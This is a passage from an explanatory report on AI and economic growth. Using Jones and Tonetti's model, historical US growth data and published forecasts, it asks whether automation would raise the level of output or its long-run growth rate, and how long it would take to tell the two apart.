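where K includes the machines that replace workers and β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If twice as many machines produce twice as much, β is 1. If land or some other fixed input holds production back, β is lower.

Their equation for ideas uses the letter φ for what is called 1−φ here. With that translated, growth accelerates if

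λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

To see why, suppose output rises by 1% and the economy spends constant shares of output on machines and research. Capital eventually rises by 1%, which adds β% to output. Research effort also rises by 1%, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by λ/(1−φ)%. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, that is 1/3.1, or 0.32%. If β is 1, the first 1% of additional output leads to another 1.32%, which leads to a further 1.74%. Research adds only 0.32% for each 1% of additional output because ideas keep getting harder to find. But capital alone adds another 1%, so any contribution from research makes growth accelerate.

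Research contributes 0.32, so the sum exceeds 1 if β is above 0.68. If land always earns 5% of income, β is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27. The sum would then fall below 1 only if 1−φ exceeded 20, which is more than six times the estimate for the American economy.

The sum also affects how fast growth accelerates. On this model's explosive path, ignoring wear, growth would rise from 20% to 40% a year in about 10 years if β is 1, 12 years if it is 0.95, and 37 years if it is 0.75.

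Erdil and Besiroglu think something similar has happened before. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people found more ideas, so growth slowly accelerated. This loop ended when people in richer countries stopped having larger families as their incomes rose. Semi-endogenous theory accounts for both the acceleration and its end. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that economists dispute the data for the distant past, and that institutions may explain more of economic history than the number of people looking for ideas.

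Other models also permit explosive growth when AI automates both activities. Jones and Tonetti list several, including Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Jones and Tonetti's own model covers the transition, while people still do some of the work.

### A model in which automation is gradual

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output comes from many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 0.3. A fixed share of output goes to research, which uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so when machines take over a task in production, they also take it over in research.

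Research adds to a stock of ideas, Q, through the usual idea production function, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. A 1% rise in Q raises machines' productivity by θk% at every task they can do, and people's productivity by a small amount, θℓ%. Machines start out much worse at some tasks than at others, so firms automate tasks one after another as machines improve.

In the main version, people always have some tasks left, but the fraction of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%, because the Baumol effect offsets the increase from newly automated tasks.

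Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the whole loop in one number, Φ, which is the percentage of additional output that a first 1% eventually generates. In their calibration for American private business, θk is 4.13 and θℓ is 0.5, and the steps are:

- Output rises by 1%, and research spending with it. With 1−φ at 3, the stock of ideas eventually rises by 0.33%.
- Each 1% rise in ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive and people 0.5%. Weighted by their shares of income, 36% and 64%, this raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about 1.8%. A 0.33% rise in ideas therefore raises TFP by 0.61%.
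- Higher output pays for more machines. Once investment has caught up, output is 0.61/0.64 = 0.95% higher.

Φ is therefore 0.95. As a formula, with s for capital's share of income,

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θℓ + θk × s/(1−s))

On a balanced growth path, output per person grows Φ times as fast as total output. If the population grows at n, then g = Φ(g + n), so

g = Φn/(1−Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1%, output per person eventually grows by 19% a year. If Φ is exactly 1, a constant population is enough for steady growth, as in Romer's theory. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is larger than the last, and growth is explosive even with a constant population.

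These results apply to the main version of the model. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a version in which machines eventually do every task, and there growth explodes even when Φ is below 1. In another version, people always keep 3% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose their curve of task difficulty to match machines' share of tasks and capital's share of income in four years between 1950 and 2023, but those figures contain no information about the last few tasks.

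### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two calibrations. The first assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American private business. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
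| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in output per person, 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | about 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | infinite around 2060 |
| Long-run growth | 19% a year | explosive |

*Results from the March 2026 version, for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero.*

If some essential tasks always stay with people, income never becomes infinite, even in the computer-industry simulation.

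The result of that simulation is better read as a length of time, because its dates are not forecasts. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the American trend, as if the whole economy had already begun to behave like the computer industry. Under these assumptions, even an economy with very strong feedback takes about forty years to reach the explosion.

### Why growth takes so long to explode

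In the private-business case, most additional research only offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year. With 1−φ at 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to sustain that rate. The loop makes it grow by about 3.9%, of which 2.9 points come from ideas and 1 from population growth. The extra 0.9 points raise the growth rate of ideas from 1% to only about 1.009% in a year, and that rate takes almost ninety years to double. The economy may be heading for 19% growth, but it would not get there within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

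In the computer-industry case the margin is much larger, and growth more than doubles in the first twenty years. Machines get about 10% better each year, but output per person at first grows by only 4.2% because of weak links, the essential tasks that people still do and improve at by only 0.5% a year. To get past that limit, firms have to keep reducing the human share of tasks. When σ is 0.3 and capital's share of income is steady, each halving of the human share multiplies output per person by about 2.7. Income can become infinite only after a very large number of halvings, each taking less time than the one before.

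The formula for the date of a singularity, with Φ−1 as the excess feedback, gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or 23 years. In the full simulation, the singularity takes almost twice as long to arrive. Jones and Tonetti describe the formula as a rough approximation because it treats the economy as a single quantity, whereas machines and ideas accumulate separately.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with the more explosive results of Davidson and colleagues. The two models are more similar than this contrast suggests, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case, despite bottlenecks. They differ mainly in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that growth could explode, "but slowly". He gave the example of self-driving cars, which had taken more than twenty years to develop after a 2005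 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers?

A Φ of 0.95 is so close to 1 that small changes in the assumptions can turn steady growth into explosive growth. Φ would be 1.02 if φ were −1.8 instead of −2, or if a 1% rise in ideas made people 0.7% better at their tasks instead of 0.5%. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% by introspection, to be consistent with the slow human improvement that their historical estimates suggest.

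They also give a shortcut for estimating Φ from past data:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, and 3% is the growth rate of total output. With x at 1.7%, a σ of 0.1 gives a Φ of 0.80 and long-run growth of about 4% a year. A σ of 0.3 gives a Φ of 0.98, slightly more than the exact formula gives, and a σ of 0.5 gives 1.30, which implies explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred value for σ would therefore change Jones and Tonetti's conclusion about the long run.

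An error in x could change it in the other direction. If the true automation rate were half the language model's estimate and the other inputs stayed the same, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth 1.3%, lower than today's. Long-run growth also depends on population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and the 0.33% labour-force growth that Korinek and colleagues assume, it would be about 6% instead of 19%. With a constant population, it would fade towards zero.

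The forecast for 2060 has changed much less between versions than the long-run result. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, Φ was above 1 in the main calibration and output in 2060 was 19% above the old trend. By March, Φ had fallen below 1 and the gain was 13%. Jones's slides in May show about 15%. Jones and Tonetti marked the March numbers as preliminary and published a new version in November 2026, so the March numbers may not be final.

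Some of the acceleration in the private-business simulation may not come from automation. The model's estimates of automation and human improvement imply that output per person should already have been growing by about 2.9% a year. To match the data, Jones and Tonetti include another component of productivity that falls by 0.6% a year, perhaps because the economy was using its resources less efficiently. In the simulation, they let this decline fade slowly to zero. If it disappeared by 2075, that alone could account for the rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%.

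### Is past automation a good guide to AI?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago. Coey was commenting on the January draft, but the March version has the same structure.

One of Coey's objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task by the same percentage, while real inventors can concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. That would speed up automation, but inventors had the same incentive before 2023, so historical automation rates already include some of this effect. Growth would be faster than in the simulation only if AI made it easier than before to direct research at bottlenecks.

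A more serious limitation is that the single stock of ideas rules out a feedback loop in which AI research improves AI before it improves anything else. Because research and production use the same mix of people and machines, the model cannot represent an economy where machines do almost all software research while people still do most other work. Davidson and colleagues study this sequence, and many AI developers expect it.

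Coey also suggests that AI could change the idea production function by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries (a higher φ) or choose better research directions (a higher λ). There is little systematic evidence on either effect, but Φ is so close to 1 that even a small improvement would make growth explosive.

Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose numbers grow through investment, to Jones and Tonetti's model. This alone might change little, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task the machines can do, and investment increases the number of machines. Digital workers would matter if they could do many of the tasks that today's machines do badly, which would make the curve of task difficulty much flatter than history suggests.

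The blogger Bayesian Investor expects AI systems that can learn many different kinds of tasks to raise annual growth to at least 30% by 2040. AI can complete increasingly long tasks in METR's tests, and the blogger argues that this trend will extend to physical work. In the version of the computer-industry case that Jones presented in May, growth reaches only 13% by 2040. The blogger thinks Jones's model would produce the higher forecast if it used earlier dates for capable robots, so the dispute is mainly about those dates. The weakest step in the blogger's argument is extending the trend from software to physical work, because METR's tests provide little evidence of how quickly companies can build and install robots.

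Jones and Tonetti respond to some of this by treating their two calibrations as extremes and expecting the real transition to be a mixture of both. The computer-industry case allows for a break with the past, but only one as large as a single industry has already experienced, so it may be too slow if AI can soon do most human work. But even the private-business case could be too fast if the language model overestimated past automation. Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, yet they think economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

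In this model, a sudden jump in what AI can do would not necessarily change the long-run growth rate. If machines took over a large group of tasks at once and automation then continued at its old pace, Φ would stay the same and the jump would raise only the level of output, though possibly by a lot. With Φ at 0.95, a one-time gain of 1% leads to more machines and research and eventually grows to about 20%, because 1/(1−0.95) is 20. Most of that gain would take a century or more to arrive.

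Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his journal article, writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. He has not used weak links to argue that AI will have little effect. Since June 2026 he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

### Which kind of effect follows from which kind of automation?

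The table assumes that σ is below 1, that ideas get harder to find, as in semi-endogenous theory, and that energy and materials don't run short. "Partly" means people still do some essential tasks.

| | Research not automated | Research partly automated | Research fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production not automated | No effect from AI. | Level effect if machines stop taking over research tasks. Growth effect if they never stop. | Growth effect if the population grows. Explosive growth if ideas improve the research machines enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. |
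| Production partly automated | Level effect if machines stop taking over tasks. Growth effect if they take them over permanently faster than in the past. | Level effect if automation stops. If it continues, growth effect when Φ is below 1 and Φn/(1−Φ) exceeds the old growth rate, and explosive growth when Φ is above 1. | Growth effect or explosive growth on the same conditions as in the cell above, if ideas also keep improving people's work in production. Otherwise, level effect. |
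| Production fully automated | Level effect if machines cost too much to replace themselves. Growth effect if they are cheap enough. Explosive growth if human researchers also keep improving them. | Explosive growth if machines are cheap enough and keep improving, with faster acceleration than when people do all the research. | Explosive growth if λ/(1−φ) + β is above 1. Growth effect if it is exactly 1. Only transitional growth if it is below 1. |

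## Can a long one-time gain be told apart from permanently faster growth?

If AI raises output by a fixed amount, its effect on annual growth depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A very large gain that arrives slowly can look the same as a permanently higher growth rate for longer than a human lifetime. To tell the two apart, economists have to wait until growth slows again or find other evidence that it will.

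### How the speed of adoption sets the growth rate

A gain that multiplies output by M over T years adds M^(1/T) − 1 to annual growth. The table applies this formula to the 18% gain that Jones and Tonetti report for infinitely productive cognitive work, Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks, and a tenfold gain in between.

| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
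|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Hundredfold | 58% | 17% | 4.7% |

*Extra growth per year, on top of any growth that would have happened without AI.*

All nine entries are level effects. The hundredfold gain passes Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% threshold for explosive growth if it takes ten years but not if it takes thirty. If it were spread over a century and added to ordinary growth of 2%, people would see growth of almost 7% a year for their whole lives, and they could not tell from the growth rate alone that it would end.

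New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users take them up. Suppose AI follows this S-shaped curve and takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent. If AI eventually raises output a hundredfold, it adds about 6 percentage points to annual growth at the start of those 30 years, 18 in the middle and 6 at the end. For the first 15 years the growth rate keeps rising, as it would at the start of an economic explosion.

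### What makes a transition long

Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity. Its contribution to growth, they argue, depends on how quickly the economy reaches the higher level, and economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

Thomas Edison was just starting to experiment with electric lighting in the 1870s. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones notes that fifty years later electrification had transformed factories and city life. Jones cites a similar period, about fifty years, for computers.

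In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that a technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity rises in the official statistics only later. A firm that wants AI to handle a whole process, such as paying its suppliers, first has to connect it to its own records and software. That can be expensive, and outsiders can't easily observe how much the firm spends.

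Checking the results takes time too. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that earlier digital tools sped up searching and calculating, while AI produces drafts that can be convincing but wrong. Where someone is accountable for the result, as in law or medicine, an expert still has to check it. Frey cites a study of customer support in which AI raised productivity by 14% on average, and a trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025. AI has improved a great deal since that trial, so the 19% is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. Frey's argument about institutions holds up better, because courts, insurers and regulators change their rules much more slowly than AI companies release models.

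The economy also has to build the necessary capital. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that prices have risen for memory chips and other data-centre inputs. They expect further rises for a time while demand exceeds production capacity. Even without shortages, investment responds slowly. In Solow's model, with a weight of one quarter on capital, 3% growth and 5% of capital wearing out each year, half of the adjustment takes about twelve years. The earlier saving example took about thirty years because it assumed that no capital wears out.

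### 150 years of growth at about 2%

American output per person has stayed close to a trend of 2% growth a year since 1870, but *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) shows that growth was above or below that rate for decades at a time.

| Period | Annual growth in output per person |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
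| 1870–2007 | 2.03% |

Part of the rise after 1929 comes from better measurement. From 1950 to 1973, growth was about half a percentage point above the long-run average. An economist in 1973 could have concluded that the rate had risen permanently, but growth was below that average for the next 22 years. Anyone studying AI's effect on growth could make the same mistake.

Computers produced a shorter surge in productivity growth. Frey notes that output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the surge faded. It faded even though firms kept their computers and the computers kept getting better, which is what we should expect from a level effect.

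A decade of fast growth can also be a recovery. American output fell far below its trend in the Great Depression and then grew unusually quickly until it was back on the old path. Economies don't always return to their old path, though. Japanese output per person reached 86% of the American level in 1995 and had fallen to 75% by the time Fernald and Jones wrote. They found this hard to explain with standard growth theory, which predicts that a financial crisis has no lasting effect on income.

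Economists can read the 150-year record in two ways. Growth may have a steady, separate source, such as many small improvements to ordinary products, while each great invention raised the level of output too little or too slowly to stand out. In that case, AI would add something to the usual 2% growth, at least for a while. Or perhaps, as Jones suggests, a succession of great inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI might only be the next in that series.

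A series of one-time gains can look like steady growth. If inventions arrive every twenty years and each raises output by 50% before the next arrives, output grows by about 2% a year for as long as the inventions keep coming. If the gap between them lengthens to thirty years, average growth falls to 1.4%. To raise growth permanently to 3%, AI would have to help people make such inventions every fourteen years. If AI were only one more such invention on the usual schedule, growth would stay at about 2%.

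The slowdown after 1973 and the computer surge that followed fit the idea of a succession of one-time gains slightly better, because growth weakened and then recovered with a new technology. But that is one episode, with many other possible causes. Nobody has observed a modern economy that went decades without a major new technology, so we can't tell from the record what growth would have been without them.

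### How much of past growth could last?

Fernald and Jones also try to separate the lasting part of American growth from the temporary part. From 1950 to 2007, output per hour grew by about 2% a year. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this to better education and other improvements in workforce quality, 1.2 to a rising share of workers in the advanced countries doing research, and 0.4 to growth in the population those researchers come from. The ratio of capital to output contributed almost nothing.

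The stock of ideas grew by 1.61% a year while the number of researchers grew by 4.2%, so each 1% increase in researchers went with a 0.38% increase in ideas (1.61/4.2). About 3.1 points of the 4.2% came from the rising research share and the rest from population growth. Multiplying each part by 0.38 gives the research figures of 1.2 and 0.4 points.

Only the contribution from population could last, as in Jones's later breakdown. Fernald and Jones estimate it at 0.4 points, compared with 0.3 in the later breakdown. The gains from schooling were already fading. Americans born before 1950 got steadily more education than their parents, but the increase then slowed and has stopped for the most recent generations that Fernald and Jones examine.

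This calculation assumes that all growth in ideas comes from research and that semi-endogenous theory is correct. In Schumpeterian theories, a constant research share is enough to sustain growth, so a much larger part of the 2% could continue. The calculation also gives no timing. Fernald and Jones expected China, India and other emerging economies to keep the number of researchers growing quickly for at least several decades. China produced almost no PhDs in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it was producing 25% more than the United States.

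Economists who look for the effect of AI may be comparing growth with a baseline that is itself falling. Suppose growth without AI slows from 2% to 1.5% while AI adds half a percentage point. Measured growth stays at 2%, and AI appears to have had no effect. This would happen whether AI had raised the growth rate permanently or was producing a one-time gain that was still under way.

### Why rival theories agree for decades

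Better theory would help if economists could test it on the growth that follows an increase in research. Atkeson and Burstein (2011), in *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy*, show why that is difficult. Their model includes several of the main growth theories as special cases, and they use it to study a subsidy that permanently raises research labour by about 10%. In the long run the subsidy costs the government 1.1% of output a year.

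They ran the experiment with φ, the exponent that describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, set to −1.6 and then to 0.96. The first value comes from Fernald and Jones. The second makes the model behave almost like Romer's theory, where φ is 1 and more research raises growth permanently. They also varied how much new firms contribute to total productivity. In a version with "business stealing", new firms partly take over products that other firms already make, so their spending on innovation contributes less.

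| | φ = −1.6 | φ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain after 20 years, no business stealing | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Productivity gain after 20 years, with business stealing | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Eventual productivity compared with the old path | 3.8% higher | about 12 times as high |

In the version with business stealing, two theories whose long-run predictions differ by a factor of twelve are only 0.4 percentage points apart after twenty years. Output per worker normally varies around its trend by 2% to 3%, so nobody could detect a difference that small.

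The theories make similar predictions at first because φ matters only once the stock of ideas has changed. Without business stealing, the additional research raises productivity by 0.26% in the first year whatever φ is. Each later year's addition is smaller than the one before, by 6.8% if φ is −1.6 and by 0.1% if φ is 0.96, so the gap takes a long time to become visible. Output also falls by about 1.1% when the policy begins, because workers leave production for research, and it stays below its old path for 6 years in one version and 15 in the other.

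AI could increase research effort by far more than 10%, which would make the theories' predictions diverge sooner. In the earlier example where the number of researchers doubles, the paths of total factor productivity (TFP) for φ = −2.1 and φ = 1 are about 3% apart after ten years. After 25 years they are 11% apart, well outside normal fluctuations. So even if research doubled, telling the theories apart would take more than a decade.

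### How long does it take to notice faster growth?

Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, meaning that it typically misses its average by about that much. The average of n years of growth then has a standard error, or typical error, of 1.5/√n points. By a common rule of thumb, a change has to be at least two standard errors in size before economists take it seriously. For a half-point rise in growth, this requires

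2 × 1.5/√n = 0.5

so √n is 6 and n is 36 years.

Larger increases in the growth rate can be detected much sooner. Detecting a quarter-point rise takes 144 years, a one-point rise 9 years, and a three-point rise one year. The explosive growth that some models predict would be obvious almost as soon as it began.

The 36-year estimate for detecting a half-point rise is optimistic. It assumes that economists know the old average growth rate exactly. If they estimate it from 150 years of equally variable data, the wait is 47 years. Even if they knew the old average, a real half-point rise would pass the test after 36 years only half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured rise too small as too large. The calculation also treats each year's growth as independent, which makes long runs of good or bad years less likely than they have been in practice. For example, growth was half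 a point above average from 1950 to 1973, but the increase wasn't permanent.

Passing the test would show that growth had been faster, but not that it would stay faster. The 18% gain spread over 30 years raises annual growth by 0.55 percentage points, which takes about 30 years to detect, so growth would be falling back by the time economists could be reasonably sure it had risen. If the same gain arrived in ten years, it would raise annual growth by 1.7 points. Economists could detect the rise after about three years and its end about three years after it was over, so they could identify it as a level effect in well under two decades. They could detect a hundredfold gain over a century within a year or so, but could not tell that the faster growth was temporary until the century was nearly over.

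### American productivity in late 2026

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the latest quarterly growth in output per hour in American business outside farming. The 3.6% is an annual rate, meaning how much productivity would rise in a year if it kept growing as fast as it did in those three months. Growth is rarely that steady, and the rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

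Productivity grew by 2.1% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. If growth varies as much as the detection example assumes, an average over six and a half years has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is as large as the increase itself. The faster growth would have to continue for 25 years before the increase equaled two standard errors. The current rate also equals the average since 1947, so the slow period before it may be the unusual one.

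Revisions add to the uncertainty. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

Even if the pickup is real, AI is probably not its main cause. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent improvement likely reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects eventually. Frey adds that a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure, which removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively, grew just 0.2% over a year, when the headline figure was 1.8% at an annual rate.

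Studies of firms and industries are somewhat more encouraging. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who report gains from AI and expect larger ones, particularly in finance and high-skill services. Measured gains lag behind perceived ones, and most firms use AI only lightly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, which uses data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the result is weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

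### Why a data-centre boom is not a productivity gain

A new data centre adds to GDP while companies are building and equipping it, whether or not anyone later uses it to produce more. Soto and colleagues estimate that spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed meaningfully to American growth from the start of 2025 to early 2026. But in some quarters imports offset much of that contribution, because many of the computers came from abroad and GDP counts only domestic production.

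Suppose companies start spending $100 billion a year on data centres, of which $60 billion pays for imported equipment. GDP rises by $40 billion in the first year. If they spend the same amount the next year, GDP stays $40 billion higher, but the spending adds nothing more to growth. If they stop, growth falls. Construction alone therefore has at most a level effect, which lasts only while the construction continues.

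A lasting gain has to come from what people do with the computers. Output per hour is a better measure of this than GDP, but it also rises when workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to exclude that effect. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may still credit some of AI's benefits to equipment, and that services are especially hard to measure because statisticians often have to infer output from revenue. If AI lets a law firm review the same contracts for half the price and statisticians miss the price cut, the firm appears to produce half as much.

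### Statistics that could give an earlier answer

Soto and colleagues suggest watching the gap in productivity growth between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. Productivity already grows faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries such as construction and hospitality, but the trends in all groups have been fairly stable over time. A widening gap could reveal the effect of AI before national figures do, but it would not show whether AI had raised the level of output or its growth rate.

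Capital's share of income is more informative on that point. If σ is below one and firms stop automating new tasks, the Baumol effect shrinks the share of income that goes to machines as they improve. In the earlier example, where machines take over tasks that make up a third of the economy's costs and then improve by 10% a year, their share falls from 33% to 16% within ten years. If automation continues at a steady pace, the share can stay constant, and if machines take over every task, it approaches 100%.

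Workers received 52.9% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Automation could be part of the reason, but in that quarter prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and labour costs per unit of output at only 1.3%. When prices rise faster than these costs, labour's share falls even if machines take over no new tasks. The rest of income includes profits and rent as well as the earnings of machines, so a falling labour share is a weak signal unless it lasts for years and coincides with faster productivity growth.

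Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, could distinguish between the theories of ideas much sooner than economic output could. In the ten years after the number of researchers doubles, research productivity falls by 42% if φ is −2.1 and doesn't fall at all if φ is 1.

The comparison is harder in practice, partly because TFP growth varies so much that even a ten-year average can be off by half a percentage point. Individual technologies are easier to track, because engineers can count the transistors on a chip and farmers can weigh a harvest. Economists would also have to include AI in research effort, for example by counting the computing power that laboratories use. If they counted only people, research productivity would seem to rise whenever AI did more of the work, even if ideas were still getting harder to find just as quickly.

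The most direct evidence would be how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 19% of tasks in 2023 and that this share had been shrinking by about 1.7% a year. At that pace, the share would fall to 16.0% after ten years, and at twice the pace, to 13.5%. A one-time jump in what machines can do would make the share drop quickly and then return to shrinking at the old pace, while permanently faster growth would need the faster pace to continue. Economists could see this difference without waiting for output to respond.

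No statistical agency measures how much work is automated. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI, but a yes can mean anything from one employee using a chatbot to a fully automated department. Jones and Tonetti's own estimates come from a language model and could be wrong by a factor of two, which is as large as the difference economists would be looking for. Even perfect data would leave some uncertainty about future growth, because in their simulations an economy that will eventually automate everything grows for 75 years at almost the same rate as one that never will.

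## What do published forecasts assume about the years after the gain?

Growth data may take decades to show whether AI has had a level effect or a growth effect. Until then, forecasts are the main place to find out which one people expect, and three questions help in reading them:

- How far above the path without AI does output rise?
- How many years does that take?
- How fast does output grow afterwards?

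Most published forecasts leave out what happens to growth after the gain. Many also give only an annual rate, which means little without the number of years it lasts. An extra percentage point of growth makes output about 10% higher than it would otherwise be if it lasts ten years, and 63% higher if it lasts fifty.

### One number for two effects

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025 by extra annual growth, which ranges from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The list puts temporary and permanent growth in the same column.

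One entry, of 2.8 points, comes from a 2023 article by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. They assume that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, so output rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. Spread over ten years, this adds about 1.8 points a year. They also assume that additional innovation adds one point to growth "in perpetuity", which is the only part of the 2.8 points that is a growth effect.

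Without AI, productivity in the example grows by 1.5% a year and is 35% higher after twenty years. The one-time gain raises this to 59%, and adding the permanent extra point raises it to 93%. Adding the combined 2.8 points to annual growth for all twenty years would give 132%.

A permanent extra percentage point of growth takes about 17 years to add as much output as the one-time gain, and there is much less support for it. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, semi-endogenous theory implies that making researchers 30% more productive eventually raises TFP by about 9%, after which growth returns to its old rate. Even in Romer's theory, where the effect on growth is permanent, 30% more research would raise a 1.5% growth rate by only 0.45 percentage points.

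### The same formula with different inputs

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) both use Hulten's rule to forecast the gain in total factor productivity over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
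| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The ten-year gain is the product of the first four rows. Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's because all four of their inputs are higher, and the first is three times as high. If Acemoglu had used their value for only that input, his forecast would have been 2%.

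Even that input depends on how an economist reads a rating scale. Acemoglu relied on a study that sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. He left out the category scored 0.5 and took that score to mean exactly half of a task. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, points out that the category covers tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Arnon includes these tasks, gives more weight to tasks that AI could do almost entirely, and gets 40% instead of 20%.

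Both forecasts are now out of date, because they rest on ratings of what GPT-4 could do and on early trials of AI at work. Their method is still useful, since anyone can put in newer numbers. Acemoglu thought his figure might be too high, because the early trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He lowered his initial estimate from 0.71% to 0.53% to allow for harder tasks.

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without the formula, assuming that AI would resemble earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to growth if it matched the digital boom in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe. Over ten years, these rates would raise output by about 8% and 14%.

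None of these annual rates applies after the tenth year, as the MIT Stone Center notes about its own calculator. The formula gives the size of a one-time gain, which is then divided by ten to get an annual rate. A team at the International Monetary Fund that applied the formula to Europe limited its forecast to five years because the formula doesn't capture longer-term changes. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call the figure of 0.68 points a lower bound because it leaves out this possibility.

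### A projection to 2075

Arnon's projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is unusual because it continues long after the fastest growth ends. Arnon starts from Acemoglu's formula and adds an adoption timeline based on how quickly workplaces took up personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. Those technologies reached 40% to 50% of workers by the end of the first decade, and adoption then slowed sharply.

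Arnon expects firms to automate a little under a quarter of the 40% of GDP that AI could affect. That is just under 10% of GDP, rising to about 15% over two decades. The saving in labour costs rises from 25% to 40%. On these assumptions, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution halves by the end of the 2030s and keeps shrinking. In 2035, TFP and GDP are 1.5% higher than they would be without AI. The gap grows to nearly 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075.

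In Arnon's forecast, growth stays a little less than 0.04 percentage points a year above its old rate, because industries that use AI heavily, such as software, also tend to improve faster, and Arnon expects AI to make them a larger part of the economy. This permanent increase is a growth effect by definition, but by the rule of thumb for detecting faster growth, economists would need more than 5,000 years of data to notice it.

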